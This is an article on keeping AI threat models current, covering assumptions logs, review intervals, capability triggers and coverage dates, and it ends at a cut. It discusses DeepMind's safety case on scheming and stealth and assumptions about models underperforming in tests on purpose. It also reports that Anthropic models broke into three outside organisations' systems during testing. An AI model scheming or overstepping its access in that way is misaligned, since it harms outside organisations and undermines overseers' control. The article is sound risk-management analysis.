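# Keeping AI threat models current: horizon scanning, review cycles and comparable assessments

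## What an AI threat model assumes and how it goes out of date

An AI threat model describes who could use an AI system to cause serious harm, or how the system could cause it by itself, by what route and under what conditions. The method comes from cybersecurity and national security. AI developers apply it to a short list of extreme dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes two approaches. Some analysts start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that sets off a financial crash, and look for the points where an AI model could help. Others start from what a model can do and project how somebody might misuse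 it.

Either way, they end up with a chain of factual claims. Some concern the AI, but many concern people, prices, laboratories or banks, and each was true, at best, on the day somebody checked it. Developers then base tests and safeguards on these claims. When one of the claims stops being true, the tests still produce numbers, but readers misinterpret them.

Several other terms depend on this one. A capability threshold is a described level of AI ability at which a developer says it will need stronger safeguards. Meta, for instance, has named PhD-level proficiency in biology as an ability that could enable one of its threat scenarios. Uplift is how much more an actor can achieve with an AI system than with the other means available. The Frontier Model Forum reports that, as of June 2025, Anthropic measured risk before safeguards against a fixed 2023 baseline, while Microsoft, Meta and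 Amazon compared a model with whatever people could already get. With a moving baseline, a model's uplift shrinks each time a rival releases something similar, even though nobody is safer. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that shifting baselines can let absolute risk climb across the whole field without anyone noticing. An entry such as "little uplift" therefore can't be checked later unless it gives the baseline and the date.

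A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The term comes from industries such as nuclear power, rail and aviation. The threat model comes near the start of the argument, and most of the later steps follow from it.

### How a threat model picks the tests

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) lays out the steps for cyberattacks. The developer wants to claim that its model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test that directly, so the paper breaks the claim into risk models, each with an actor, a kind of harm and a target. Its worked example is a technical non-expert who uses the AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The paper uses this risk model to derive proxy tasks, which are tasks that evaluators can run and where performance tracks skill at real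 attacks. Here they are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver hunts for a string hidden in a practice system. The paper then sets a pass mark. The safety claim fails if the AI lifts the non-expert to the level of the next actor up, a "cybersecurity apprentice". Last, evaluators choose how to run the tasks, for instance with the AI working alone or with a person at the keyboard.

If the actor changes, nearly everything below changes too. A state's hacking unit would bring its own tools and private data, so evaluators would need harder tasks, a higher baseline and far more effort to draw out the model's full ability. Goemans and colleagues tell developers to evaluate at least the "easiest" risk models, reasoning that an AI model that cannot help with the least demanding attacks is unlikely to cause high concern elsewhere. That seems fair for a weak model, but the reasoning no longer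 applies once the model can help with the easy attacks.

Some links in the template are explicitly assumed, with no evidence under them. It assumes that every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks has been identified, along with every key reason why a test might miss a model's real abilities. It also states, as of November 2024, that earlier language models had not led to novel kinds of cyberattack and that the models of the day were very unlikely to underperform in tests on purpose. Anyone who reuses the template in late 2026 has to check both of these statements again.

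A wrong premise early in a threat model's reasoning does more damage than a badly run test. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case on scheming (an AI covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend) rests on the premise that a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, so DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for both. Six outside reviewers challenged this premise in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), citing the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without any concealment. If a single accepted change can do that, a model with poor stealth scores and access to the right update channel may still be dangerous, and more stealth tests will not show whether it is. The outage was an accident, so it is not evidence that a clumsy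 saboteur would get a harmful change accepted. But it does show that the premise needed evidence, and the reviewers found only a short analogy with the oversight of human employees.

### Four ways of going out of date

A threat model most obviously goes out of date when the AI improves. It may assume that an attacker needs an expert for some step, which stops being true when a later AI model can supply the expertise. Improvement can also open a route that the old threat model did not contain. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of long context, where context is the text that an AI model can take in at once. Analysts had been thinking about biological knowledge that a model picks up in training, but with a long context, a user can supply that knowledge in the prompt. A developer who had counted on gaps in the training data would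 have to redo the assessment.

A threat model can also go out of date when the AI stays the same but the tools, prices or access around it change. Someone may connect the AI to software that carries out long tasks step by step, or a provider may cut its fees until a thousand attempts cost what ten used to. If another developer publishes a comparable model for anyone to download, safeguards on the first one lose most of their value. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a case that affects ordinary businesses, in which a supplier changes its model without notifying the firms that build on it.

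Actors and defences also change, with or without AI. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) expects its worked argument to need revision when the non-AI parts of a route to harm get easier, or when someone discovers a clever jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards). A bank may add a check that closes a route, or drop one that everyone relied on. AI developers can't easily see much of this. Goemans and colleagues note that national security concerns can keep methods of attack out of public view, and Ziosi and colleagues find that assessments built on capability thresholds often neglect the threat landscape. A developer that tracks only its own models' scores will miss most of these changes.

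The evidence also ages, even when nobody has noticed any change, because it describes particular models, users and tools at a particular date.

### A sound trial of superseded models

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, who worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025 on tasks that model parts of a dual-use virology workflow. All of them had internet access, and about half also had the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

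By the time the paper came out on 18 February 2026, newer models had superseded the ones in the trial. Even during the trial, the latest models barely featured, because GPT-5 arrived on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35.

The trial's results look like a modest benefit to novices from AI, though the size of that benefit is quite uncertain. Even on the day the trial ended, they did not support the conclusion that AI gives novices no uplift. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few people finished in either group that the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

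The trial is still decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not multiply success on a typical task by much more than 2.6 for novices with four hours of instruction. It is also still a reason not to infer a model's practical help directly from its score on a written biology test, although it can't show how large the gap between the two is for a 2026 model. The internet-only results should age more slowly than the rest, since they describe what novices manage without AI. About 55% of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected newcomers to find difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Any threat model that relied on this difficulty was therefore weaker than it seemed, even before considering AI.

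The trial cannot support claims about current models, people with more practice at using them, or models joined to specialised biology tools, which Hong and colleagues say had improved since the trial. It also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and the team cautions against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. A threat model should therefore record "novices get little practical help from AI" with the date August 2025 and the names of the models tested, and put "unknown" for today's models. The developer can no longer cite the old finding as reassurance once it has lapsed, although the lapse is not evidence that the danger has arrived.

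### Writing an assumptions log

An assumptions log lists the factual claims that a threat model depends on. It records each claim's evidence, date and owner, along with the observation that would overturn it. Each claim also has an indicator, something observable that the owner tracks because a change in it bears on the claim. Ziosi and colleagues recommend something similar for a risk register, which is an organisation's standing list of its risks. They say it should record the assumptions behind each risk identification and keep versions as those assumptions change.

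Invoice fraud is a safe example to use. A fraudster poses as a known supplier and asks a firm's accounts department to pay into a new bank account. Suppose a developer sells a general AI assistant and has a threat model in which a fraudster with no access inside the firm uses the assistant to write tailored messages, and a clerk pays. The entries below illustrate the form of a threat model and are not findings about real fraud.

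| Assumption | Evidence and date | Owner | Indicator | Overturning observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person must steer the assistant through an exchange that lasts several days | 50 simulated exchanges, March 2026: the assistant finished none unaided | Evaluation lead | Exchanges finished unaided, for each new model | The assistant finishes 3 or more of 50 |
| A tailored exchange costs about £3, too much for bulk use against small firms | Price lists and logs from the same simulations, March 2026 | Pricing analyst | Monthly cost of a standard exchange | The cost falls below 30p |
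| The fraudsters are established groups, not newcomers | Interviews with fraud teams at three banks, November 2025 | Threat intelligence lead | Share of cases that the banks trace to first-time offenders | Two of the three banks put the share above 20% in one quarter |
| Most firms ring the supplier on a number already on file before changing bank details | Survey of 200 customer firms, January 2026: 81% do | Customer security manager | The same survey question, every six months | The share falls below 60% |
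| Without AI, about 2 in 100 fraudulent requests succeed | Bank loss data for 2024, published June 2025 | Risk analyst | Success rate in the yearly data for cases with no sign of AI | The rate leaves the range of 1 to 4 in 100 |

Filling in such a table means following the route to harm and writing down what has to be true for each step to work or fail. The last column matters most, and the owner should complete it before the next result comes in, because it is easy to find reasons to discount a result once it is known. The figure in that column should mark the point at which the threat model would change. For example, if a tailored exchange costs less than 30p, small firms become worth attacking in bulk, and the developer's tests need to focus less on how persuasive one message is and more on how many exchanges one account can run at once.

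Laying the claims side by side also makes their weaknesses easier to see. The entries on steering and on cost rest on the same simulations, so a flaw in those simulations would undermine both. The entry on established groups rests on interviews from November 2025. Nothing has overturned it, but the interviews are now eleven months old and no longer support it very well. The entry on phone calls covers whether firms make the call but not whether the call would catch the fraud, which needs its own entry. The baseline in the bottom row will get harder to measure every year, since AI-written messages leave few signs and there may soon be little unaided fraud left to compare with. If the entry on cost is overturned, the update might wait for the next fixed review, but overturning the entry on steering should probably start a review at once, as a jump in capability would.

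### Dynamic safety cases and key risk indicators

Two published proposals cover part of this work. Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases in 2024. As Lee and colleagues describe the idea, the developer uses "checkable safety arguments" to link the claims in a safety case to live measurements, called safety performance indicators. They also describe a management system that helps people revise the case, partly automatically, as the AI system changes. When a measurement changes, people should be able to trace it directly to the claim that depends on it.

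Lee and colleagues turn this into a pattern for updates. The top claim is that a system remains acceptably safe after a given update. It rests on a formal procedure for making the change, a comparison with the previous version that finds no statistically significant worsening, indicators that stay within bounds declared in advance, and a record of who approved the revised case. The comparison is open to doubt because a small enough test will almost never find a significant worsening. The laboratory trial had the same problem, despite having far more care and money behind it. The scheme also suits assumptions that can be checked against automatically collected data, such as test scores and usage logs, better than those that require someone to ask. For the fraud log, someone has to call the banks' investigators to find out what they think about newcomers.

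Campos and colleagues come from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. They use a key risk indicator, a measurable signal of the level of risk, such as a model's score on certain tasks, and a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, the level of risk that it commits not to exceed, and then writes if-then rules that state what value the control indicator must reach once the risk indicator reaches a given value. Any two of the three quantities determine the third. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives a fictional example in which a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The developer must then keep its security at a specified level so that the chance of more than $500 million in economic damage stays under 1% a year. If the developer can't reach the required level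 of control, development stops until it can. Assessors, at least, have adopted these terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses them to evaluate developers' own safety policies.

Key risk indicators are easy to confuse with the overturning observations in an assumptions log. A key risk indicator shows how close a known danger has come, assuming the threat model is right, while an overturning observation shows that the threat model is wrong. Suppose an AI model scores 55% and the threshold is 60%, so it appears safe. If attackers have since acquired software that makes a 40% model as useful as a 60% model used to be, the threshold is too high, and no score below 60% will reveal that. Campos and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to track external indicators too, such as growing use of language models in cybercrime or changes in the tools that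 people combine with them. They also concede that current methods make it hard to establish the numerical link between a score and a level of harm. But their suggested risk register has fields for the owner, the risk level, both kinds of indicator, the mapping between them and an action plan, and none for the assumptions that justify the mapping. Anyone who adopts the scheme should add that field.

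### Assumptions that nothing could overturn

A log usually becomes useless when it fills with entries that no observation could show to be false. "Firms have adequate payment controls" resembles the entry about phone calls, but it is useless because, after a fraud, its owner can always say that the controls were adequate and the clerk was careless. "Current models offer no meaningful uplift to sophisticated actors" is worse, because each reader can interpret "current", "meaningful" and "sophisticated" differently. A simple check is to describe an imagined observation to two colleagues separately and ask each whether the entry would still be true. If they disagree, the entry needs rewriting.

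The central claim of DeepMind's scheming case is that the model cannot cause "severe harm", but the case doesn't define the phrase. The reviewers had to supply a definition before they could start: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Besides CrowdStrike, they cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software release. Knight Capital's loss is too small to count as severe harm under their definition, while the CrowdStrike outage qualifies, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Without a threshold, DeepMind could dismiss both examples and a critic could insist on both, and neither would have to concede.

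*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also calls for the safety case to state explicitly what observed behaviour would invalidate it, and to justify how long it stays valid. The AI-specific reason it gives is that situational awareness and some of the abilities that underlie stealth make a product more useful, so the developer is working to increase the abilities whose absence the safety case depends on. A threat model entry that relies on such an absence will go out of date quickly, and its owner needs to know what result would invalidate it.

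That result does not have to be a number. For an assumption such as "no criminal group is attempting this", the owner would only need to write "one police force reports a confirmed attempt", as long as they have also arranged to hear from the police.

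## Reviews on a fixed schedule

An observation can only overturn an assumption if somebody is looking for it, and people stop looking when, for example, the owner of an entry changes jobs or the survey behind it loses its funding. A fixed review cycle is a crude remedy in which people re-examine the threat model on a set date, whether or not anyone believes it has changed. Its main advantage is that nobody has to argue for holding the review. But a lot can change between reviews, so whoever sets the interval is also deciding how much unexamined change to accept.

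### The intervals in force

Developers have set themselves intervals ranging from three months to a year, partly because the intervals apply to different things. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its threat models, the evidence about what its AI models can do, its safeguards, and the risk it thinks remains. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* set yearly intervals for reviewing the frameworks themselves, meaning the companies' rules for assessing their models. Google's overview mentions only a "periodic" review, and the yearly minimum appears near the end of the document. Meta also holds workshops where experts look for new catastrophic outcomes and new routes to them, which is much closer to reviewing a threat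 model, but it gives no interval for these workshops.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) and California's SB 53 both set a longer review interval for a developer's framework and a shorter one for assessments made under it. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. SB 53, in force since January 2026, binds large developers of frontier models.

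Two public assessments are useful for comparison. An international panel of experts writes the International AI Safety Report for governments. The UK government's national risk assessment covers the emergencies the country might face, most of them unrelated to AI.

| Source | What people review or report | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Report, including threat models | Every 3 to 6 months |
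| Google | Framework | At least once a year, sooner if Google has reasonable grounds to think that its adequacy, or the company's adherence to it, has materially suffered |
| Meta | Framework | At least once a year |
| Meta | Threat-modelling exercises | "Periodic" |
| EU Code of Practice | Framework | At least every 12 months, with an early-review clause much like Google's |
| EU Code of Practice | Report on each of the developer's most capable models on the market | At least every 6 months, with exceptions |
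| SB 53 | Framework | At least once a year |
| SB 53 | Summary for the state of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies |
| International AI Safety Report | The whole field | About a year between full reports, with shorter Key Updates in between |
| UK national risk assessment | National emergencies | Formerly a fixed 2 years, now rolling |

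The yearly figures are upper limits, and at least one company has moved faster. Google published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026, roughly nine, eight and seven months apart. But this is weak evidence that anyone re-examined the threat models each time. The changes Google lists for April 2026 include new, lower capability levels to track and stricter security for some risks, but also a description of its governance and a glossary. A developer can revise a framework without checking any of its factual claims about attackers, or recheck them all and leave the framework unchanged.

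The International AI Safety Report kept its long cycle but added two Key Updates between the full reports of January 2025 and February 2026. The panel published them in October and November 2025 to cover developments that it did not want to leave for the next full edition. The UK government replaced its fixed cycle with rolling reassessments. That makes sense for an office that monitors floods, pandemics and cyberattacks, which may change at different rates. But in a rolling process, reviewers may never get to a risk that attracts little attention. A developer that adopts this approach should probably still set a date by which someone must have reviewed every risk.

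### Choosing an interval

How often a threat model needs review depends partly on how fast AI models improve. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If the time horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) over T months. At D = 4, a model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long after 3 months, 2.8 times as long after 6 and 8 times as long after 12. If models could complete one-hour tasks at one yearly review, their successors could complete tasks that take a full working day by the next.

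The trouble is that estimates of D change quickly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put the doubling time for cyber tasks at 8 months in November 2025. It cut the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and newer models then exceeded even that trend. The effect on a fixed interval is large:

| Doubling time (D) | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
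|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 4.7 months | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |

Suppose a developer chose a six-month review interval in November 2025 because it could tolerate growth by a factor of 1.7 between reviews. By February 2026, it would have needed to review every three and a half months to stay within that limit. D therefore belongs in the assumptions log too, and two successive models well above the trend might be enough to justify revising it.

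The same arithmetic can be run backwards, from how much room an assumption has left. Call the room m: the task length at which the assumption fails, divided by the length that current models manage. The room lasts D × log₂(m) months. Some of that time is already spoken for, because evidence is never quite fresh when a review comes out and a new safeguard takes time to build. If these delays add up to L months, the longest safe interval is:

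T = D × log₂(m) − L

In the invoice-fraud log, the developer assumes that a person must steer the assistant through an exchange lasting several days. Suppose the assistant can do an hour's worth of skilled work unaided, and the whole exchange needs four hours' worth. These made-up numbers give m = 4, or two doublings, which take eight months at D = 4. Subtracting one month for ageing evidence and two for building a safeguard means the review must happen within five months. At D = 8, the limit is thirteen months. A yearly review is therefore frequent enough at D = 8, but at D = 4 the gap between reviews is more than twice as long as it should be.

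Google uses a similar margin. It sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical capability level, and a model that crosses the threshold might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If those assessments are three months apart and D is 4, the alert threshold should be no higher than about 60% of the critical task length. Google describes its alert thresholds as only "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, which sounds like a small margin by this calculation, but it also plans to test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress reduces the margin.

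Such a margin may be hard to measure well. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer between the models the company had tested and the level of concern. In October 2024 the company replaced this with informal forecasts, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough for confident predictions about the precise buffer. That seems right, so the formula is more useful for identifying an interval that is clearly too long than for choosing between four months and five.

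More fundamentally, the formula measures capability rather than risk. In the fraud example, an AI that can work unaided for an hour instead of fifteen minutes changes little, since the fraudster still has to sit at the keyboard. An increase from three hours to four might remove the need for a person, and after that, longer tasks may add hardly anything to the losses. The formula also doesn't track whether firms still phone their suppliers. The survey on that is published every six months and the bank loss data once a year, so a monthly review would mostly cover the same figures. It makes more sense to give each assumption its own checking date, and to set the review interval for the whole threat model by the assumption likely to fail soonest.

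A single curve can mislead even as a measure of capability. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, compares two results for Model 2, an AI model that Anthropic uses internally and has not released. Model 2 scored 1.5 points higher than the earlier Mythos 5 on a general capability index, which he reckons is about a month of progress. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. He suspects that the index understates Model 2's capability, perhaps because Anthropic trained it mainly for internal work. A reviewer tracking only the index would have seen little reason to hurry and would have missed the result that bears more directly on the danger of AI speeding up its own development.

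Progress can also come in jumps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Something like this happened in April 2026, between the scheduled February and August reports, when Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), it was the first model that could automatically find large numbers of severe software vulnerabilities. No plausible interval would have put a review at the time of that release, which is why developers add capability triggers and off-cycle updates to their schedules.

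### What haste costs

Anthropic started with frequent reviews, which make sense if the length of tasks models can complete doubles every few months, but later made them less frequent. Its first policy, from September 2023, required a full round of evaluations at least every three months. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months of accumulated improvements made after a model's initial training, alongside a separate trigger based on training compute.

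The immediate reason for the longer interval was that Anthropic had finished its latest evaluations three days late, as it reported in a review of its first year under the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The company said that the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability, and that a longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. More broadly, Anthropic wrote in the policy's changelog that it had found that teams with three months between deadlines had to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

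Anthropic is explaining why it relaxed its own rule, so some suspicion is fair, and a three-day overrun is weak grounds for doubling the interval. But the same review contains better support for the change. Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, or sampling many answers and keeping the best one. Leaving these out makes a model look weaker than it is. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, and it did not blame the omissions on the deadlines. Still, these are the kind of steps a hurried team would skip, and the resulting test would be worse than an old one because its recent date would make people trust it.

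Some of the most useful evidence takes longer than a quarter to produce. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks, and the paper came out almost six months after it ended. A developer on a three-month cycle would either leave such trials out or cite the same one in several consecutive reviews. Citing it repeatedly is fine, but readers of a review dated October may assume that its evidence is also from October.

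A sensible compromise is to run quick checks often and more demanding ones less often. Google does a version of this when it updates a model. It first looks at the model's general characteristics and benchmark scores, may then run lightweight versions of its dangerous-capability tests, and does a full assessment if the change looks serious enough. This saves effort, but the quick checks repeat any mistakes in the threat model, however often they run. Someone still needs protected time to question the threat model itself. That work is easy to postpone on a crowded schedule because skipping it leaves no gap in the test results.

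Anthropic's current policy again sets a lower limit of three months, but the limit now applies to publishing a Risk Report rather than finishing a full round of tests. The company says it wants these reports to be more thorough than the system cards it releases with each new model, and to stay applicable for several months. The gap between the February and August reports was close to the six-month limit.

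### The coverage date

A thorough report takes time to write, and the facts can change in the meantime. Since July 2026, Anthropic has dealt with this by setting a coverage date, which can fall up to 30 days before publication. The report covers the company's models and actions as of that date. It may include later information, but Anthropic does not guarantee that this information is complete. The company expects the change to make its higher standard of thoroughness easier to meet, because staff no longer have to add very recent developments at short notice.

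The August 2026 report was published on 14 August with a coverage date of 15 July, the longest gap allowed. Claude Opus 5 came out between those dates, so Anthropic did not have to cover it in that report. thezvi comments that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while.

Until the next report is published, no report has to account for events after the latest coverage date. With a six-month interval, this blind period can last up to seven months. The latest Risk Report is complete only to 15 July 2026, so if Anthropic publishes the next one on the last permitted day, in mid-February 2027, an event on 16 July could go unreported until then. At D = 4, task length grows by a factor of about 3.4 in seven months, compared with 2.8 in six. Off-cycle updates shorten the wait for information about a much more capable model, but they do not cover every change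 in attackers or safeguards.

The extra month seems to have improved the August report. During tests earlier in the year, Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. A letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, gives the dates Anthropic reported. The earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A report published on 15 July would have missed the incidents, even though the April one fell well inside the period it covered. The August report included them, and SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic cited them when it raised its rating for the risk of AI models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low".

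So a coverage date limits what a report has to include, but it can't guarantee that the company knew what was going on by that date. The August report also disclosed a lapse in safeguards, which had lasted eleven months according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). That is nearly twice the longest interval allowed between Risk Reports. A scheduled report can disclose such a lapse only if someone inside the company has already found it, and a shorter interval would have helped only if the reviewers had checked that the filters were on.

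Outside reviews appear even later. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates frontier AI, published its review of the February report's section on automated research on 8 May, more than two months after the end of February, and still expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. This was 97 days after the report's coverage date, although they describe the review as relatively lightweight. If Anthropic had been publishing every three months, its next report would have been due 25 days after this review.

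## Reviews triggered by a jump in capability

A capability trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that starts a review outside the regular schedule. Developers write triggers for releases like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, months before its next scheduled report. Nobody can directly measure how much more dangerous one model is than another, so every trigger relies on a proxy that tends to rise with the danger, and it fails when the two don't rise together. The proxy may be the computing power spent on training, a test score, or the opinion of the developer's own experts.

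### Training compute

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a numerical review trigger. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one tested comprehensively. One way to qualify was a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for algorithmic improvements.

The adjustment works through performance. Suppose researchers know how the results of a baseline model, trained with an amount of compute C, would improve if they trained it with more. They then find the amount C′ at which it would match the new model on relevant tasks, such as coding and science. The increase in effective compute is:

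K = C′ / C

If a developer doubles its training compute and also finds a method that gets twice as much out of each operation, K is 4 and the trigger fires.

Reaching the trigger led to a comprehensive assessment, which Anthropic aimed to finish within about a month. The assessment began with a review of the threat models, to make the case that staff had mapped the most likely and consequential ones and left out none that carried substantial risk. The policy required no further testing for a model below the trigger, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could still order an assessment. An error in measuring K could therefore delay the threat-model review along with the tests.

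Anthropic called the measurement of effective compute an open research question and said it might replace the metric. The definition also applies to a pretrained model, meaning one that has finished the first and usually largest stage of training, and much recent progress has come after that stage. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 is more capable. A reviewer who counted only training operations would have had no reason to re-examine anything when GPT-5 came out. Effective compute is a better measure because it also accounts for improved algorithms, but measuring it at the end of pretraining still misses whatever the model learns later.

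Anthropic tried to cover this gap with its second condition, the six-month limit on accumulated post-training improvements. It counted these improvements in calendar months because it had no metric for their effect. The condition would therefore trigger a review after six months of minor adjustments but not after two months of breakthroughs.

The compute condition would probably have triggered few extra reviews at the ordinary pace of progress, and was mainly useful in case progress sped up. In a footnote on another subject, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a hypothetical year in which training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold increase in effective compute. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes ln 4 / ln 9 of a year, or about 7.6 months, so the six-month condition is met first. If progress doubles in speed, to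 81-fold a year, the fourfold increase takes only 3.8 months, so the compute condition comes first.

### Early-warning scores and saturated tests

Test scores measure danger more directly than compute does, at least when the tests are based on the threat model. Google bases its early-warning tests on its threat models and uses them with alert thresholds set slightly below each critical capability level. For an updated model, however, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) requires a full assessment only if the new version has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and if Google also believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

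The second condition avoids wasting tests on irrelevant improvements, but staff have to apply it using their existing threat model. If that threat model omits a route to harm, an improvement that opens the route will look harmless. For example, a longer context could easily have seemed like just a convenience for people with long documents.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google's staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which usually consists of safeguards. If they judge the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level, they may move the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable if the test was easier than its designers intended, but it is also an easy way to avoid acting on a warning. The owner of the threshold should record in the assumptions log the old value, the new value and the evidence for the change before anyone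 tests the next model.

A test can also stop working as a trigger when it is saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Suppose a developer starts a review whenever a model scores 10 percentage points more than the last reviewed model. Once a reviewed model has scored 92%, no later model can set off the trigger, however capable it is. On a chart, the scores level off, which a hurried reader may mistake for slowing progress. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report acknowledges that some of the company's own tests are saturated.

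The obvious remedy for a test that saturates is to prepare a harder one in advance. Anthropic did something similar in its 2025 policy for AI systems that could automate AI research. It set an early checkpoint, which was the ability to complete a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Anthropic considered it safe to assume that a model below this checkpoint was also below the more serious thresholds. Once a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic had to start testing for those thresholds directly. Any test used as a trigger could have a similar rule. For instance, a score above 90% could start a review of whether the test is still informative.

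Replacing tests makes it harder to keep triggers constant. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped using evaluations specified in advance, partly because its most accurate tests changed so often that it was impractical to have its board approve them beforehand. Instead, it required a case that each model was far enough below the thresholds. This let it use better tests but gave outsiders less to check.

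### "Significantly more capable"

In its current policy, Anthropic promises to publish off-cycle updates as well as scheduled Risk Reports. Each update analyses how an individual model changes the company's earlier conclusions about risk. An update is due when Anthropic publicly releases a model that it judges to be "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. These risks are chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

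A second rule covers models that Anthropic uses internally. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an update after determining that such a model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of all the models it has already analysed. This shorter list of risks leaves out chemical and biological weapons, presumably because the public can't use an internal model.

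Relying on judgement lets experts consider odd behaviour, a new tool or a surprising result that no metric would capture, without waiting for somebody to fix a saturated test. But Anthropic does not define "significantly", and the 30 days start when the company makes its determination, not when it starts using the model. If staff began using a model on 1 March and took until 1 June to conclude that it posed significantly greater risks, the update would be due on 1 July.

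The rule can also miss a series of small steps. Anthropic could release five models, each slightly better than the last, and analyse the risks of each in its system card. Each time, it could fairly say that the new model was not significantly more capable than the previous one, even if the fifth was far more capable than the first. Nobody would have to assess the combined change until the next scheduled report. The 2025 policy avoided this problem by comparing each model with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment, so small improvements added up.

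Anthropic is not the only developer to have removed numbers from its triggers. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and found repeated cases of this. Google DeepMind, for example, once defined a threshold for AI research as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version referred only to "historical rates", but when Google DeepMind announced it, the company said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

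Zhu counted 86 material changes in Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite and judged that the company's announcement did not clearly identify 58 of them. According to Zhu's coding notes, the announcement never mentioned dropping the fourfold rule. These counts depend on how one reads the announcement, and Zhu was the only human coder, working with language models. But anyone can confirm that the fourfold rule is missing from the current commitments. Its absence matters because an outsider could at least have asked Anthropic for the value of K, while the current term, "significantly", has no number to ask for.

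### When a developer cannot rule out the danger

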